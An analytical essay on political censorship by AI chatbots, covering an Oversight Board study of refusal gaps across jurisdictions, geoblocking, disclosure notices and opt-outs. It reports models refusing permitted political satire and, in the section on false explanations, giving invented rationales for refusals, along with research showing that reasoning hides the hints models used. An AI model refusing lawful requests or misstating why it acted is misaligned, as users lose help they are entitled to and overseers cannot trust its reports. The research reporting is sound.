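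The company, then, should judge a single order by its effects, considering which answers would disappear and whether evidence of a real threat justifies losing them. This works less well when a government asks for discretion over future answers, because there are no effects to examine yet. A chatbot that must avoid whatever a ministry later calls "biased" or "destabilising" could end up avoiding almost anything. The company can best predict how the ministry will use that power by looking at how it has used similar powers before, and the signs of pretext are most useful for judging that record.

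## Should one country's speech rules affect users in another?

When a Turkish court blocked 50 of Grok's posts in July 2025, X hid some of them only from users in Turkey, so people elsewhere, such as in Brisbane, could still read them. A chatbot that refused every user's request to mock Turkey's president would impose the same rule on people who have never lived under Turkish law.

A rule justified by local culture or law loses that justification where the culture and law do not apply. An auditor can therefore ask whether the reason for a rule still holds where the user is. Some reasons hold everywhere. Naming the victim of a sexual offence harms her wherever the reader lives, and a leaflet calling for murder is dangerous in any country. But reverence for the Thai king is at most a reason to restrict a chatbot in Thailand, so applying that restriction to users in Australia is not localization.

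### Ten models questioned from Australia

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models apply restrictive speech laws to users outside the countries that have them. It chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each jurisdiction, it named four targets: a high office, a person, an institution such as the House of Lords, and the government as a whole.

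The Board put seven requests about each target to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticizing the target. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. The Board made every request five times, which should have produced 14,000 answers, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

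On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board also counted flattering or neutral flyers as refusals. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions (%) | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
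| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 59 |

Two models refused nothing, so the gap is avoidable. Google made one of them, but it also made Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of the clearest gaps. A developer's nationality or general outlook therefore can't fully explain the gap.

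Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. A model that only applied the law of the place named in the request would have treated Taiwan like Japan. Some models may instead have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive.

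The models did not generally favour repressive governments when asked for opinions. They refused 41% of these requests for both permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in the answer or the reasoning behind it, compared with 12% for permissive jurisdictions. Many of these answers therefore look like warnings. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about China's authorities, however, were favourable. Requests involving violence showed no significant difference because the models refused more than 90% of them for both groups.

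### How much the study can support

The Board says it cannot determine the cause of the gap. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor writes that inadequate checking by developers, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

The Board worries that models might not help people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but it never tested that case. Its flyer request instead described a protest in the country concerned. Handing out a flyer in Bangkok could put someone in prison, so a refusal might be meant to protect that person. The limerick is a better test because the request doesn't specify where it will be used. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, so the 34% figure overstates how often they refused the limericks.

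The Board also accessed the models through developer APIs, with the cloud providers' optional content filters switched off, so the results don't show what users of the companies' own apps would have seen. Ten hand-picked jurisdictions are a small sample, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

Other evidence is mixed. Yadav and colleagues found that the country in a prompt had no effect on how often models refused. But Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were far more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or invented place. Liu's experiment and the Board's are better suited to detecting an effect because they changed the place and kept the wording fixed. The country in a prompt probably does affect refusals, at least for China.

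The Associated Press asked several of the companies for comment and received no immediate reply, according to Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) notes that the Board wants to extend its work beyond Meta, has no formal influence over the other companies and relies on Meta for funding. The Board therefore has an interest in finding a problem it could help solve, but it published its prompts and methods, so others can check the result. In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert took the findings seriously and stressed that their cause remains unknown.

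### How a rule spreads without an order

A model can apply Thai law to users in Australia without anyone ordering its company to do so, because it can learn the rule from its training text. Thai speakers who mock the king risk prison, so they publish little satire about him, while news reports and legal guides repeatedly mention him alongside arrests. A model trained on this text may learn that jokes about the king are forbidden without learning that the ban is specific to Thailand. The state media that Waight and colleagues studied can affect models in the same way.

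Developers' caution can also extend one country's speech rules to users elsewhere. Developers train models to avoid helping people break the law or get hurt. A model often has no information about where its user is, so when a request mentions Thailand, it may apply Thai law to someone in Brisbane. Several refusals in the Board's study cited local law or safety, though a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused. A developer may never notice the problem if its testers ask only about American and European politicians.

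A restriction can also reach users in other countries when companies reuse a model. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, cites a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of these concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. If a developer meets this requirement by tuning the model's weights and then publishes them, a Brazilian company that builds a homework helper on the model may also import the refusals. Qiu and colleagues warn that people using such a product may not know this. China's government gave its order to the Chinese developer, not to the Brazilian company.

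A model's restrictions do not always carry over when it is reused. DeepSeek made some smaller models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, found only limited censorship in these smaller models. The Brazilian company should therefore test the model it has downloaded instead of assuming that it is censored or uncensored.

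The Board calls this spread "censorship-by-proxy". When the spread is accidental, the label describes the effect on users better than it describes the developer's conduct. But a developer that has seen the evidence and leaves the restriction in place has a weaker excuse, because it is choosing to keep applying a foreign government's rule.

### Three earlier disputes over reach

Courts were already facing this problem in 2000, when two French groups sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site. Displaying such items was illegal in France but legal in the United States. In *LICRA v. Yahoo!*, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to prevent access from France. Yahoo argued that this was technically impossible, but a panel of experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of users in France from their internet addresses.

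A French court ordered Yahoo to block access to its auctions of Nazi items only in France. In January 2001, Yahoo banned the items for all users but denied that the order was the reason. An American judge later held that enforcing the order in the United States would violate the First Amendment, but an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling the question. Whatever Yahoo's motive, the ban shows how a local rule can become global, since a single worldwide policy is often cheaper for a company than a different one for each country.

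The next dispute concerned the "right to be forgotten", which lets people in the European Union (EU) ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names. Google removed such links from its European sites but left them on others, such as google.com. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, demanded that Google remove them from every version of its site. Google refused, but offered to hide the links from anyone searching from within the EU, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 for refusing its demand.

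The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the dispute in *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019). According to the Court's *Press Release No 112/19* (2019), Google had to remove the links only from the versions for EU countries and discourage users there from finding them on other versions. The Court's reason, according to the summary in IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019), was that the balance between privacy and freedom of information is likely to vary significantly around the world. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court, had warned that if Europe ordered worldwide removals, other governments could do the same under their own laws.

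Nine days later, the same court was more permissive about worldwide orders. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a leader of Austria's Green party, wanted Facebook to remove a comment that called her a corrupt oaf and a traitor, along with any equivalent posts. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Facebook and digital rights activists criticised the ruling, especially for extending removal to "equivalent" content, a term they considered vague.

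The two rulings are closer than they seem, because the Google judgment also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. But the Austrian case better shows the danger of such orders. The comment insulted a politician, which is the kind of speech that lèse-majesté laws punish. If an Austrian court may order an insult to an Austrian politician removed in Thailand, it is hard to explain why a Thai court may not order an insult to the Thai king removed in Austria. A company can avoid this problem by applying each order only in the country that issued it, unless the reason for the order also holds elsewhere.

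### Blocking by country

*Geographic blocking* means withholding content only from people in a particular place. A website estimates each visitor's country from their IP address and hides a page if the law there requires it. People can evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Social media companies often use geographic blocking to comply with a local law while keeping a post available elsewhere.

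This is harder with an AI model. A company can block a single web page because the page already exists and has an address. A limerick does not exist until someone asks for it, and users can phrase the request in endless ways. As Liu and colleagues put it, restrictions on models attach to "requests rather than items". The company therefore needs a rule that covers every request for a joke about the king, and that rule will also catch some requests the law allows.

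Another difficulty is that a company normally serves users in many countries with the same weights, so if it trains the model to refuse the limerick in Thailand, the model may refuse it in Australia too. The company can prevent this by tuning a separate version for Thailand, as OpenAI does for its localized products, or by leaving the weights alone and adding an instruction or filter that operates only there. Ball and Hackemann describe such instructions and filters as easy to change but superficial, which makes them the best place for a restriction that should apply in only one country.

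The developer of an AI model may not know where a user is. When someone in Bangkok uses an app built on the model, the request may reach the developer from the app's server in Singapore. Once people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can't block anything by country. A developer that publishes a model's weights should therefore keep local speech rules out of them.

Geographic blocking limits how far a bad rule spreads, but the rule is just as bad where it applies. A student in Bangkok who is refused a limerick about the royal family is no better off because a student in Brisbane can get one. Geographic blocking may even help censors, because a company will more readily agree to a government's restriction if it can impose it without annoying customers elsewhere.

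An auditor can check whether a restriction affects users in other countries by requesting a limerick that mocks Thailand's king from both Bangkok and Brisbane. If the model refuses only in Bangkok, the company has limited the restriction to Thailand. If it refuses in both cities, the auditor can ask from Brisbane for a limerick about another country's king, to check whether the model refuses to mock any monarch.

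### When the material is for use inside the country

Suppose a Thai woman living in Brisbane asks for a flyer criticising the king and says her friends will hand it out in Bangkok. Thai law applies to her friends, who could go to prison under section 112. FIDH's *The unsayable* (2026), a guide to the law from an international human rights federation, covers the authorities' overly broad interpretations and violations of defendants' right to a fair trial. She may also be in danger, because Thailand punishes this offence even when people commit it abroad and could arrest her when she next visits her family.

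Keeping people out of prison can therefore be a valid reason to refuse even in Australia. The model doesn't have to accept that the king should be above criticism to act on that reason, but the reason doesn't require it to refuse either. The woman probably knows the danger better than the model does, and she and her friends may have decided to accept it. The model can address the danger without enforcing the ban by warning her about section 112 and then writing the flyer. The warning would protect someone who didn't know about the law and leave the decision to the people taking the risk.

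Refusing is easier to defend when the danger falls on someone who hasn't agreed to it. If she asked the model to put a neighbour's name on the flyer, or to send it to a list of phone numbers in Bangkok, the police could question people who never chose to take part.

The Thai government might also object that foreigners should not organise protests in its country. It would have a fair complaint if a foreign agency posed as a group of Thai students. But a rule against such deception would protect every country, and the model should apply it just as strictly to a fake students' group in London. The rule would not stop the woman in Brisbane from writing openly to her friends.

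## Does telling users what was withheld make filtering acceptable?

A company that limits a restriction to one country still has to decide what to show users there instead of the withheld answer. Suppose a woman in Ostrania asks a chatbot who approved the use of live ammunition during the bread protests. The interior minister did, but the law forbids linking any official to the shooting. The chatbot can respond in four ways.

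| Response | What she sees | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Silent filtering | An account of the protests that never mentions an approval | Nothing, unless she already knows that someone approved it |
| Deflection | A paragraph about how the police train their officers | Ask again, if she notices that the chatbot changed the subject |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that" | Look elsewhere, without knowing whether a law, a company policy or a fault is to blame |
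| Notice | A statement that Ostrania's public order law bars naming officials in connection with the shooting, and that the answer leaves out a name | Look for the name elsewhere, complain to the authority responsible, or campaign against the law |

Silent filtering does the most harm, because the user has no reason to doubt the answer and may repeat it to others. Deflection, which was common when researchers questioned Chinese models in Chinese, can mislead her in the same way. If a notice says that a minister's name was withheld, she still doesn't have the name, but she knows there is one to find.

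### Rules that work only in secret

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret policies in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. If a plan would fail because everyone would resist it once they knew, it probably wrongs them.

Rules on honorifics, or against naming the victims of sexual offences, work just as well when the company announces them. But if a chatbot said it had removed evidence of ministers' corruption, readers would want to see that evidence, which would defeat the purpose of the order to remove it.

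John Rawls made publicity a condition of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), meaning that the principles governing a society should be ones all its members can know and still accept. People can't judge whether a limit on speech is fair if they don't know it exists.

Some honest rules need secrecy. A spam filter stops working once spammers know which words trigger it, and restaurants can clean up before a food inspector's visit if it is announced. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that officials may keep a secret if the public has had the chance to debate whether to allow secrets of that kind. By that standard, a company could publish its rule against helping people build bombs but keep the filter's trigger words secret.

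Openness is only weak evidence in favour of a rule, though secrecy is good evidence against it. Kant also warned that passing the test does not make a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide what he is doing. China, for example, openly publishes its ban on content "harming the nation's image".

### Google's notice in China

Google opened a filtered Chinese search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. nart (2006), in *Google.cn Filtering*, found that it dropped whole websites from the results, including BBC News and Human Rights Watch. But when Google filtered a search, it added a notice that some results were not shown because of local law and regulation, according to a translation by the Internet Governance Project.

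In its *Human rights caucus briefing* (2006), a statement for members of the US Congress, Google conceded that the line telling users pages had been withheld was not "a tremendous advance in transparency" but called it a meaningful step. The line didn't identify the missing pages or the law involved. Human Rights Watch asked Google to publish its list of blocked terms and to link to an outside site explaining each removal.

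In late July 2006 Yahoo added a notice like Google's to its Chinese search engine, perhaps in response to criticism, according to Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*. Yahoo was then censoring about as heavily as Baidu, and more heavily than Google, so users couldn't tell from the notice how much a company filtered. Google's notice disappeared when the company closed its filtered service in March 2010. Google (2010) wrote that Chinese officials had made it clear that self-censorship was a "non-negotiable legal requirement".

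### Twitter's labels and the Lumen database

Until 2012, Twitter could comply with a country's law only by removing a post for everyone. That January, Twitter (2012) announced that it could now withhold a post in one country and show users there a box reading "Tweet withheld". It promised to act only on legal requests it believed valid, and to share information about them with Chilling Effects, a public database of takedown requests. Global Voices pointed out that activists could use such records to track censorship, and that anyone who saw the box could get around the block.

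Wendy Seltzer founded Chilling Effects in 2002 at what is now Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The database was later renamed Lumen, and by the end of 2021 it held over 18 million notices covering nearly 4.5 billion web addresses, according to Lumen's *About Us*. It let outsiders see how a company handled requests across many posts, which a label on a single post could not show. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the news site Rest of World used Lumen's records to check how the company was responding to governments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Elon Musk’s Twitter is helping governments shut their citizens up* (2023). Of 971 government requests, Twitter had complied fully with 808 and partly with 154, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

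Twitter had stopped sending data to Lumen on 15 April 2023, about two weeks before that report. Lumen attributes this to a review of the company's data-sharing policies, and still lists it as not sending data. Lumen depends on companies volunteering data, and 15 of the 25 current and past contributors on its list have stopped or paused, though some were small firms that have since closed. Google remains the largest contributor. X, as Twitter is now called, still withholds posts by country, but outsiders have lost the easiest way to study the requests behind its decisions.

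### A status code for legal blocks

When a website can't supply a page, it returns a code for the reason, such as 404 when it can't find the page. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) introduced code 451 for pages withheld because of a legal demand. The number refers to *Fahrenheit 451*, Ray Bradbury's novel about burning books. The response should also state who made the demand, under what law, and which people and pages it covers. Bray's humorous example blocks a page in Roman Judea under the *Lex Julia Majestatis*, a Roman treason law.

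Few websites adopted HTTP status code 451. In *Implementation Report for HTTP Status Code 451 (RFC 7725)*, Abraham, Canales and colleagues (2017) found 526 hosts using it in July 2017, only 17 of them among the million most popular sites. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube did not use it for individual items. Two years later, *ICLab* (2019), a project that measured censorship from many countries, observed just 23 websites returning the code.

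Other sites explained their blocking without using the 451 code. When the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, some foreign sites blocked European visitors rather than comply. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) identified 74 sites that stopped loading normally in Europe. Only seven returned 451, while 40 returned the older code 403, "Forbidden", with a page that cited the GDPR as the reason. Readers of those pages could see why they were blocked, but a researcher searching for 451 would have missed them.

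The 451 code also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, began returning 451 to people in Britain who tried to reach pirate streaming sites. Its notice linked to court orders, but none was directed at Cloudflare, according to TorrentFreak's *New Cloudflare Pirate Site Blocking May Already Involve Thousands of Domains*. A reader could not tell from those orders what had obliged Cloudflare to act.

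### False explanations from chatbots

Chatbots often explain their refusals, but the Oversight Board's study of ten models gives strong reasons not to rely on these explanations, so a separate notice may still be needed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of the Board's five requests for a flyer criticising Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, for a protest, and at one point described its rule as one that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi Jinping with the explanation that it did not produce material criticising specific world leaders, but it wrote every flyer requested about the leaders of the United States, Britain, Japan, Chile, Taiwan and Turkey.

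Five attempts per leader is few, but a difference between none and five is hard to attribute to chance, especially when it recurs across leaders. The Board concluded that the models cited rules that, as far as it could tell, did not exist. A developer could have an unpublished rule, but a rule against criticising any leader can't explain why a model criticises some of them on request.

The models may not have been hiding anything. A model generates explanations as it does any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. Training may have made it less likely to criticise the Thai king without leaving any record it can consult, so when it has to give a reason, it produces a plausible one. It may cite a policy of treating all leaders alike because that sounds more respectable than a habit picked up from news reports about arrests.

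Experiments on other tasks found the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may disclose more, but a company can also instruct a model to keep its instructions secret, as OpenAI's Model Spec permits.

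A false explanation can be worse than none. Someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot refuses to criticise any leader will see no reason to complain about how it treats the Thai king. Someone who wrongly believes that a law caused a refusal may blame a government for a company's choice, or drop a lawful project.

The notice should therefore come from the system around the model. A filter that blocks satire about the king for users in Thailand can record which rule it applied and attach a fixed message written by the company's lawyers. This is harder when the company has trained the restriction into the weights, because nothing records why the model refused. The company could run a second program that recognises requests covered by the rule and adds the message, but it would sometimes add the message to refusals that had another cause. Keeping legally required restrictions outside the weights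 makes them easier to label accurately and to confine to one country.

### What the Board recommends

The Oversight Board wants users to receive a specific notice whenever a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal government request or informal pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. The Board also recommends that developers:

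- publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's answers, from training through to use by the public;
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law;
- look for restrictions that a model has picked up by accident, report them and correct them;
- give the companies and governments that build on their models standard documents describing these measures.

The notice has a precedent in an earlier case, in which the Board asked Meta to tell users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. Meta did so in 2024. But Meta knows when a government has asked it to remove a post, while a developer may not know that its model has picked up a restriction in Thai law from its training text, and can't label that restriction until testing reveals it. Informal pressure is also hard to disclose, because an executive who softens a chatbot's answers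 to please an investor is unlikely to approve a notice admitting it.

Abraham and colleagues list useful details to give on blocked web pages, and their list would suit a chatbot too. It includes the legal source, the institution that asked for the block, the kind of content, the area covered, the date and duration, a link to the decision and a contact for appeals. A notice for the limerick would need only three sentences and a link to state that section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code prohibits insulting the king, that the company has therefore blocked satire about him in Thailand since a given date, and where the user can read the order.

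### What developers promise and publish

The Board found it unclear what principles AI developers follow when local law conflicts with human rights standards. The published commitments mostly concern the model's conversational style or older products.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its models to behave, says Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere. It also rules out deliberately weakening an answer while pretending otherwise. A model that followed these instructions would avoid silent filtering and deflection. But the constitution doesn't require Claude to give its reasons, so Claude could refuse without explanation and still comply. OpenAI's promise to flag legally required omissions goes further, though it covers only the company's consumer products.

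Google shares copies of many government requests with Lumen, including some from Russia's internet regulator and India's technology ministry. For a court order, Google generally discloses who made the request, the web addresses, the country, the date and the order itself, unless it is confidential. Meta also sends Lumen some of the orders it receives, with a summary of how it responded, unless publication would endanger someone, invade their privacy or break the law.

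Disclosure systems such as Lumen suit requests to remove particular pages and posts. If a ministry asked Google to make Gemini gentler about the prime minister, there would be no web address to list. Lumen's partial list of covered Google products includes Search and Blogger but not Gemini, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among its contributors. Both companies have published counts of government requests for users' data, but those counts don't show whether a government has asked for different answers. A useful report for chatbots would describe each demand, identify the layer of the system the company changed, and include some matched prompts whose answers changed as a result.

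### Laws that forbid the notice

Some governments forbid companies to disclose government requests. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order the blocking of online information, and rules issued in 2009 require the requests and any action taken on them to be kept strictly confidential. According to Abraham and colleagues, officials usually send internet providers block lists marked confidential. Some providers then give users few details, while others return a 404 error, as if the page didn't exist.

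India's Supreme Court upheld these rules in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because officials must record their reasons in writing, so courts can review them. That safeguard is of little use to a reader who doesn't know there is an order to challenge.

One Indian order became public because Twitter was still sending its records to Lumen. On 21 January 2023 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting told Twitter to remove 50 tweets about a BBC documentary critical of Narendra Modi's role during the 2002 riots in Gujarat. Some were by members of parliament and journalists, according to *Blog entries*, a collection of posts by Lumen. Twitter withheld the tweets in India. Without the records sent to Lumen, readers might have seen that individual tweets were missing but not that a single order covered all 50.

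Secrecy is sometimes legitimate. A public list of addresses that host images of child abuse would help people find the images, which justifies keeping the list secret but not the rule for what gets blocked. A notice could also alert a suspect during a police investigation, but that justifies secrecy only until the investigation ends. Neither reason justifies permanently concealing an order to hide a documentary.

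A company that may not disclose individual orders can still warn every user in the country, before they ask anything, that the law may require it to omit information without telling them. This does the government little harm in any particular case, and it stops users from assuming that every answer is complete. It also makes them doubt unfiltered answers, because the secrecy rule prevents the company from saying which answers were filtered. If a government forbids even the general warning, it wants people to mistake filtered answers for full ones, and the company should refuse to offer a consumer chatbot on those terms.

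### Notices that reveal the secret

A notice can also reveal information it was meant to withhold. In May 2012 Google began warning users in mainland China when a search term was likely to make the Great Firewall cut their connection. Google declined to publish the full list of terms, but outsiders worked it out from the warnings and posted it online, according to Consent of the Networked's *Foreign Policy* (2012). Within about a week, the firewall's engineers had blocked the warnings.

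Google removed the feature in early December 2012. Global Voices' *China* (2013) cites anonymous sources who said the feature was making search harder to use, while some Chinese internet users suspected a link with Google's new partnership with a Chinese company. *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship*, by the monitoring group GreatFire, called the removal self-censorship, because this time the decision was entirely Google's. The public evidence doesn't settle why Google did it. The episode shows that a notice the law allows can still fail if the censor can block it or the company finds it inconvenient.

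A notice reading "this answer omits that the interior minister approved the shooting" would reveal the restricted fact, while "some information is unavailable" would be nearly worthless. A workable compromise is to name the kind of information withheld, such as "the identity of an official". This would also work for a crime victim's name, because readers would learn why something is missing without learning who she is.

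### How people react

Notices can frighten people. In 2006 the police in Shenzhen, China, put two cartoon officers called Jingjing and Chacha on local websites to remind visitors that the police were watching. A chatbot message that cites section 112 could similarly make a student in Bangkok wonder whether someone has recorded the request. A notice should therefore describe the limits on the service without accusing the user. "We can't write this in Thailand" is less alarming than "your request violates the law", and more accurate if the user has only asked a question.

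When people notice censorship, it doesn't always deter them. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of users to get VPNs. Many of them then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China also blocks, and began reading about politics there, although they had shown little interest in it before.

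*Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) compared users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had written nearly identical posts, only some of which censors removed. Users who lost a post kept writing as much as before, and censors removed more of their later posts. Either the removal had not deterred them from writing about sensitive subjects, or the censors were now watching them more closely.

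Neither study tested a notice from a chatbot. Instagram's users had lost something they used every day, while people who have only known a filtered chatbot may accept its notices as part of the service. If notices appear often, users may stop reading them. The Instagram result suggests why a government might prefer silent filtering, since people who don't know that something is missing have no reason to look for it.

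### Does a label excuse the restriction?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), an American digital rights group, objected to treating transparency as a substitute for free speech. In 2014, with its new labels in place, Twitter withheld posts at the request of Pakistan and Russia, and later Turkey. Pakistan was the first country where Twitter did this without an office there. Twitter later reversed that decision, but EFF thought it had already set a chilling precedent.

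The objection is correct but incomplete. Under the three-part test, a restriction must be necessary, and adding a notice does not make it so. Labels may even make companies more willing to comply, since executives can tell critics that the company was open about the filtering.

Despite this objection, if a company is going to restrict an answer either way, users are better off when it labels the restriction. Someone who reads the label can discount the answer, look elsewhere and identify who is responsible. Journalists can count the restrictions and ask officials to defend them. These benefits depend on users having other sources and being free to complain, so the same notice is more useful in Paris than in Beijing.

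A notice can't show whether a restriction is localization or political censorship. Google defended its notice on Google.cn by comparing it with those it already gave in France, Germany and the United States. The wording was comparable, since a German user whose results omitted a neo-Nazi website and a Chinese user whose results omitted a human rights group's website could have read much the same sentence. To tell the two cases apart, they would have needed to know what the law prohibited and whom it protected, and a good notice would have given them enough information to find out.

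## Does an opt-out or an available alternative make filtering acceptable?

A notice is most useful to people who can act on it, for instance by switching the filter off or asking a different chatbot. Companies and governments sometimes defend a filter by arguing that users can avoid it. That defence depends on whether users can do so in practice and whether they know they can.

### What using a filtered chatbot shows

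Suppose four women in four countries ask about the shooting in Ostrania, and each gets an answer that leaves out the minister's role.

- Ana asked for this. Political news upsets her, so she turned on a setting that keeps it out of her answers.
- Bea has the same setting, but the company turned it on for her. She can turn it off in a menu.
- Cora's chatbot has no such menu, but her country has a dozen other chatbots and several of them name the minister.
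- Dina's chatbot has no such menu either, and the law imposes the same filter on every chatbot she can lawfully use.

Ana's consent is the main justification for her filter, because the filter exists at her wish and she can change her mind. But her consent wouldn't justify the setting also removing a food safety warning that embarrassed a ministry, because she never agreed to that.

Bea may like the filter, or she may never have opened the menu. Cora's choice of chatbot is evidence of what she wants only if she knows that the others answer differently.

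Dina's use of her chatbot does not show that she consented to its filtering, because refusing the chatbot would not have got her an unfiltered one. David Hume made this point about governments in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). A man carried onto a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard if his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

### The right to leave

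The political theorist Chandran Kukathas has given the best-known argument that being free to leave is enough. He based it on everyone's equal right to be free in *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He developed it in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), arguing that a community may live by illiberal rules as long as its members may leave. By this reasoning, a strict religious community could give its members a heavily filtered chatbot, and outsiders should not interfere.

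Kukathas requires very little for someone to count as free to leave. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses his example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village. She has accepted her life and nobody would stop her from leaving, so Kukathas considers her free even if she doesn't know that she could go. He also accepts that a person may lose a great deal by leaving. "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom," he writes (quoted in *The Inviolable Conscience*, Mises Review, 2005). For example, an employer who raises a worker's pay makes it more costly for her to quit but does her no wrong.

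Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of a less contented woman, Meliha, who finds her community's treatment of women outrageous but stays because she has never heard of anywhere different. Even if she had, her upbringing has left her without the skills to live elsewhere. They conclude that a right to leave is worth little unless people know of a decent alternative and can take it up. Rouméas (2023), in *The right to a fair exit*, adds that leaving should be free of "undue" costs as well as excessive ones. A chatbot company that deleted users' saved work when they moved to a competitor would arguably impose an undue cost, even if most of them could bear it.

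Filters make Meliha's problem worse because they can hide the option to leave. A chatbot that won't explain how its competitors differ, or that denies it has a filter, keeps its users as ignorant as she is. Kukathas (2001) imagined a federation whose communities could block outsiders' broadcasts and keep their members unaware that they might leave, and conceded that it might contain "not much liberty at all". But he also thought it would be dangerous to give a central authority the power to enforce everyone's liberty, because the strongest groups would probably take control of it.

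That is a good reason not to let one government or company decide what every community must hear, but it doesn't justify keeping people uninformed, since telling Meliha about other places forces nothing on anyone. The argument also does little to justify a government filtering every chatbot in its country, because Kukathas was defending small communities against states that impose their values. A person can leave a community by moving to the next town, but someone who leaves a country may lose her job and home, and needs another country to let her in.

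### Free access in Beijing

The dispute over Fatima and Meliha is partly a factual one about why people don't bother to get round a filter when they easily could. They may be content, like Fatima, or they may not know what they are missing. Chen and Yang's experiment in China (*The Impact of Media Censorship*, 2019) helps to separate these explanations.

Chen and Yang recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in late 2015 and followed them for 18 months. They set aside 331 who already had a tool for getting past the Great Firewall, and gave a random two-thirds of the others a free subscription to a fast tool that took less than a minute to set up. They also chose two-thirds at random, from those with and without the tool, to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news. These students received newsletters about blocked websites for two months, then four quizzes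 over the next two. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

Only 55% of the students who got access without encouragement activated the tool. Of those who won a free video subscription in the same way, 86% activated it within a week, so the students weren't simply ignoring their messages. Students with access alone spent almost no time on foreign news sites, even if they used the tool regularly for other things.

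The newsletters made little difference, but the quizzes did. Encouraged students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site during the quizzes, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. Over a year later, 23% of the encouraged students paid their own money to renew the subscription at a discount. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52% expected to keep their access. They also knew more about censored events and were more critical of the government, but were no more likely to protest. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that their trust in the government fell by 21.3%.

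Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how valuable uncensored news was to them. Fear was probably not the main obstacle, since a frightened student would hardly change their mind for $2.50. Ignorance of the websites wasn't the main obstacle either, since the newsletters had described them.

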